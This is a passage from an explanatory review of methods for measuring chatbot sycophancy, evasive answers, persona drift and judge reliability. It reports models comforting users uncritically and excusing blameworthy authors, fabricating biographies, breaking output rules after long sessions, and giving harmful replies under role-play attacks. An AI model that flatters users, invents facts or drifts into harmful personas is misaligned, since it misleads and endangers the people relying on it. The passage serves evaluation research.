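Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The earnings-call labels had 60 percent agreement against 56 percent expected by chance, so their kappa would be only 0.04/0.44, or about 0.09. For ELEPHANT, kappa among the annotators was at least 0.63 for every behavior. GPT-4o matched their majority label more than 83 percent of the time, with a kappa of at least 0.65, so up to about one label in six was wrong by the annotators' standard.

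That accuracy is good enough to support the large differences Cheng and colleagues found. On 3,027 advice questions, 76 percent of the models' replies comforted the user without criticism, compared with 22 percent of people's replies. The models' replies accepted the question's assumptions in 90 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent for people's. A difference of three or four points between two models would be much less reliable, particularly if GPT-4o made different mistakes with each.

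Only the second behavior on the list is close to what evaluators usually mean by agreement. Cheng and colleagues measured it on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were at fault. When readers blamed the author of a post, the models said the author was not at fault 42 percent of the time on average. A model that is lenient with everyone would produce the same result, so it would help to also give the models the other person's account of the conflict.

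Measures of sycophancy can also give conflicting results. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic on an earlier benchmark based on factual questions. Both results could be right if the two tests measure different behaviors. Evaluators therefore need to specify which behavior they are measuring rather than report a single sycophancy score.

Cheng and colleagues did use embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but only to group the advice questions by topic before the evaluation.

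### Nine kinds of answer

For evasion, the best labeled data comes from CLARITY, a task in the 2026 round of SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams test their systems on the same texts. Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, describe 3,993 question-answer pairs from interviews with US presidents. Each answer has one of three clarity labels and one of nine more specific evasion labels:

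| Clarity | Evasion label | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | States the requested information |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Conveys the information without stating it |
| | General | Stays too vague |
| | Partial | Gives only part of the information |
| | Dodging | Ignores the question |
| | Deflection | Moves to a different point |
| Clear non-reply | Declining | Openly refuses |
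| | Ignorance | States that the speaker doesn't know |
| | Clarification | Requests more details |

An implicit answer has the same clarity label as dodging, but it does provide the information, so an evaluator who defines evasion as withholding information should not count it as evasive. Using the nine labels lets evaluators decide how to count implicit answers.

The competition scores systems by macro-F1. For one label, precision P is the share of the system's uses of the label that are correct, and recall R is the share of the true cases it finds. Then

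F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, usually multiplied by 100, so rare labels count as much as common ones. About 60 percent of the answers are ambivalent. A system that labeled every answer ambivalent would get an F1 of 75 for that label and 0 for the other two, so its macro-F1 would be 25.

Turk and colleagues gave 27 labeled examples to each of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B, then combined the models' votes. The combination scored 80 on the three clarity labels, placing ninth of 41, and 59 on the nine evasion labels, placing third of 33. The top systems on the clarity labels scored 82 to 89. Most of the remaining errors confused clear replies with ambivalent ones, and human annotators also had the most trouble with that distinction (κ = 0.65).

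### Evasions that language models miss

*ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tran Tan and Dinh Thien, 2026) breaks down the errors of a single model, Grok-4-Fast, on 308 answers. The model handled open non-replies well, with an F1 of 72 for refusals, 82 for claims of ignorance and 100 for requests for clarification. It did much worse on dodging, with an F1 of 30. When it used this label it was right 83 percent of the time, but it found only 19 percent of the dodges. It labeled about a quarter of the dodges it missed as implicit answers, which wrongly treats those speakers as having given information.

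The model also labeled 42 percent of the implicit answers as explicit. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien suspect that it often counts a reply as a direct answer just because the reply is on topic. Cosine similarity has the same weakness. The two methods therefore don't provide fully independent evidence, so their agreement on an on-topic reply would not establish that the reply answers the question.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by having the judge first write down exactly what information would answer the question, then find the words that provide it. The evaluator still needs to test that instruction against human labels.

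In *PolERo*, Ștefan and Nisioi (2026) repeated the labeling for 3,574 question-answer pairs from five Romanian presidents. Three annotators trained with a linguist and labeled the test answers independently. Their kappa was 0.843 for the clarity labels and 0.678 for the evasion labels. Agreement was lowest for deflection (0.364) and general answers (0.464), so a system's errors on these two may partly reflect unclear categories. The researchers kept only questions with a single part, which should have made the answers easier to label.

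In one of their examples, a president was asked whether forests are a matter of national security. The president replied that forests are a matter of national spirit and expressed confidence that things would improve. In the English translation, six of the question's nine words also appear in the answer, but the annotators labeled the answer a deflection because it never addresses security.

Ștefan and Nisioi also trained a classifier on TF-IDF word counts, which reached a macro-F1 of 42 on the English clarity labels and 45 on the Romanian ones. GPT-5.4 scored 76 in both languages when it chose among the nine evasion labels and the researchers converted its choices into the three clarity labels. When asked for the clarity label directly, it scored 70 in English and 76 in Romanian. Word counts alone therefore carry some information about evasion, but much less than GPT-5.4 extracted from the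 same answers.

Unlike the methods that recover the question from the answer, these classifiers process the question and the answer together, so a restated question need not count in the answer's favor. The labels seem suitable for chatbots, but the human validation used politicians' answers, and politicians seldom deflect with long, sympathetic advice as a chatbot may. An evaluator would therefore have to label some chatbot replies before trusting the scores. The Romanian annotators took 69 seconds per answer on average, so 300 replies would take each annotator about six hours.

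### Fixed questions after a long session

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated fixed questions, as Luo and Laban did in their persona study, but scored the answers with a rubric and fixed rules instead of cosine similarity. They collected 57 real sessions of people working with a coding assistant, sometimes over thousands of steps. At chosen points they copied the session, added one of 25 questions about the model itself, recorded the answer and discarded the copy.

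For comparison, they put the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated every answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like an assistant) without knowing which text had come before. The drift score is

Δ = mean rating after filler − mean rating after the real session

In one case, the model scored 3 after the filler for saying it had no preference among programming languages, and 0 after the real session for choosing Python. The comparison with filler improves on most embedding studies of drift because it removes the effect of length.

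In a detailed test with one session, 17 of 23 models had a drift score of at least 0.30, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, Claude Sonnet 5 had an average drift of 0.165 across all 57 sessions. When Ding and colleagues compared judges from five model families, the average drift was positive with some judges and negative with others. An earlier comparison between judges had a kappa of 0.42 and a rank correlation of 0.75, so the judges ordered the answers similarly but often gave them different ratings. Drift was higher in Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 with every judge family, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than estimates of how much a model drifts.

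Ding and colleagues also scored the answers without a judge, using features such as length, paragraph breaks and the frequency of phrases from fixed lists. "As an AI" counted as hedging and "I love" as expressive language. These features broadly agreed with the judge, but phrase lists, like keyword matching, can miss preferences expressed in words that aren't on the list. Agreement among automated scores also can't replace a comparison with human ratings.

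"Drift" may not be the right word for the effect, because it was already present at the first point measured across the sessions and declined slightly afterwards. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect, so the particular history of a conversation mattered less than whether it contained real work.

The rule-checked test is easier to interpret. Ding and colleagues instructed 12 models to output a single command with no introduction or formatting, and used a program to check whether they complied. After the real session, the four Anthropic models broke this rule more often. Most of the others still followed it, though several wrote far longer outputs than they had after the filler. Such a check needs little human validation, because following the rule is the behavior of interest. It can't detect changes in behavior the rule doesn't cover, such as the medical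 advice a model gives.

### Measuring activations instead of text

With access to a model's internal activity, an evaluator can look for drift before it appears in the text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles, including ghost, pirate and consultant, and answer 240 questions in each. They also recorded the models' answers to the same questions without a role. The activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally while generating text, form a vector for each token. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages of such vectors:

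v = mean(activations as default assistant) − mean(activations in other roles)

A reply's position on this axis is the dot product h · v, where h is the average activation over the reply's tokens. A low value means the model's activity resembles role-play more than its usual behavior. Like the fitted projections of a frozen encoder, this method uses labeled examples to find a relevant direction instead of comparing whole vectors.

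To test whether the position predicts bad behavior, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B a role and a harmless question, then followed up with one of 440 harmful requests. Positions further from the assistant went with more harmful replies, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the tests, which correspond to 15 to 27 percent of the variance. An LLM judge decided which replies were harmful, and it had agreed with a human on 91.6 percent of 200 earlier examples. Part of the remaining variance comes from whether the role is good or evil. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful replies more often.

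An intervention also showed that the axis affects behavior and doesn't merely reflect how the model is writing. When Lu and colleagues kept the activations from falling below a typical value on the axis, harmful replies to role-play attacks dropped by nearly 60 percent, with no loss on tests of ability.

The user's influence is the main problem in measuring drift. An embedding of the latest user message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the position of the reply. Requests for code kept models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's nature moved them away. A decline over a conversation may mean only that the user has changed the subject. Asking a copy of the model a fixed question, as Ding and colleagues did, would remove much of this effect.

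Wording may distort activation scores too. In the experiment by Ait Hou and Hwa, neurons responded more similarly to the same word in two senses than to two words with the same meaning. The effect was weaker in later layers. In GPT-2, their measure of how far word form outweighs meaning fell from 0.74 in the first layers to 0.29 in the last. The effect was also concentrated in a few directions. Removing 20 directions, at most 1 percent of the total, closed 37 to 51 percent of the gap between shared words and shared meanings, and removing 50 reversed the gap.

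These results come from individual neurons at a single word. The Assistant Axis uses a different set of activations averaged over a whole reply, so the size of the effect on the axis is unknown. One could measure it by having a model give the same answer in the same role with different vocabulary and checking whether its position on the axis changes.

### Entailment between replies

An evaluator can also use an NLI model to compare an earlier reply with a later one. Semantic entropy, a method for detecting unreliable answers, uses entailment labels to group answers by meaning. The evaluator samples several answers to one question and puts two of them in the same group if each entails the other. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is

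H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

H is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, however they are worded, and grows as they spread over more groups.

Semantic entropy alone does not measure drift. Suppose eight of ten answers about ibuprofen tell the user to see a pharmacist first and two say there is no need. H is then about 0.50. If a later version of the model gives two answers that recommend the pharmacist and eight that don't, H is still about 0.50, although the usual advice has reversed. To detect this change, the evaluator has to sort the old and new answers into the same set of groups and compare how many of each fall into each group.

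Requiring entailment in both directions can also be too strict. "Ask your pharmacist before you combine them" roughly entails "Talk to a medical professional first", but the reverse doesn't hold, because the professional could be a doctor. The two replies would go into different groups even though both send the user to an expert. For most evaluations of drift, contradictions are a more useful signal than a lack of two-way entailment.

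Entailment is closer than cosine similarity to what an evaluator wants to know, but an NLI model can rely on shared words, as the HANS tests showed. A larger language model can compare the texts instead. Both methods need the same tests for word overlap as an embedding score.

### Judges and embeddings on the same replies

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) directly compares an LLM judge with an embedding score on a large set of replies. Its measure, NameRank, tests whether language models recognize particular people. The judge compares the biography a model writes against a reference and decides whether the model recognized the person. The researchers also computed the cosine similarity between each biography and its reference.

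Excluding refusals, the mean similarity was 0.88 for the 84,518 replies the judge counted as recognition and 0.80 for the 43,831 it did not. The two distributions overlapped so heavily that no threshold could separate them. The largest disagreements between the judge and the similarity scores involved researchers with common names, for whom models confidently wrote entirely false biographies. An invented biography of a computer scientist still mentions computer science, so its embedding stays close to the reference.

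The judge supplied the labels, so the embedding score could at best have matched it, and any mistakes by the judge would count against the embedding. The invented biographies are more persuasive because their facts show which method was wrong.

Judges have their own biases, some of which could favor one chatbot over another. In Ben Natan and Tsur's bets, a simple judging task, all four models favored the last answer. Other known biases include a preference for longer replies and for text by the judge's own model. An evaluator can counter the order effect by running each comparison in both orders. Length bias and self-preference are harder to remove, but asking a narrow factual question, such as whether the reply endorses the user's claim, leaves less room for them than asking which reply is better. Hand-labeling a sample of each chatbot's replies would show whether the judge makes more mistakes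 with some chatbots than with others.

The remaining argument for embeddings is that they take less computation than a judge. A judge has to process every prompt and reply in full, and each additional judge or separately scored behavior requires another pass. Shah and colleagues chose keyword matching partly because their experiment produced 17.7 million persona replies. But evaluators rarely need to score every reply. A random sample of 1,000 estimates a model's agreement rate to within about three percentage points, however many replies there are. Even separate estimates for all 275 personas in all 13 models, with 200 replies each, would have required only 715,000 judgments, about 4 percent of the number needed to score every reply.
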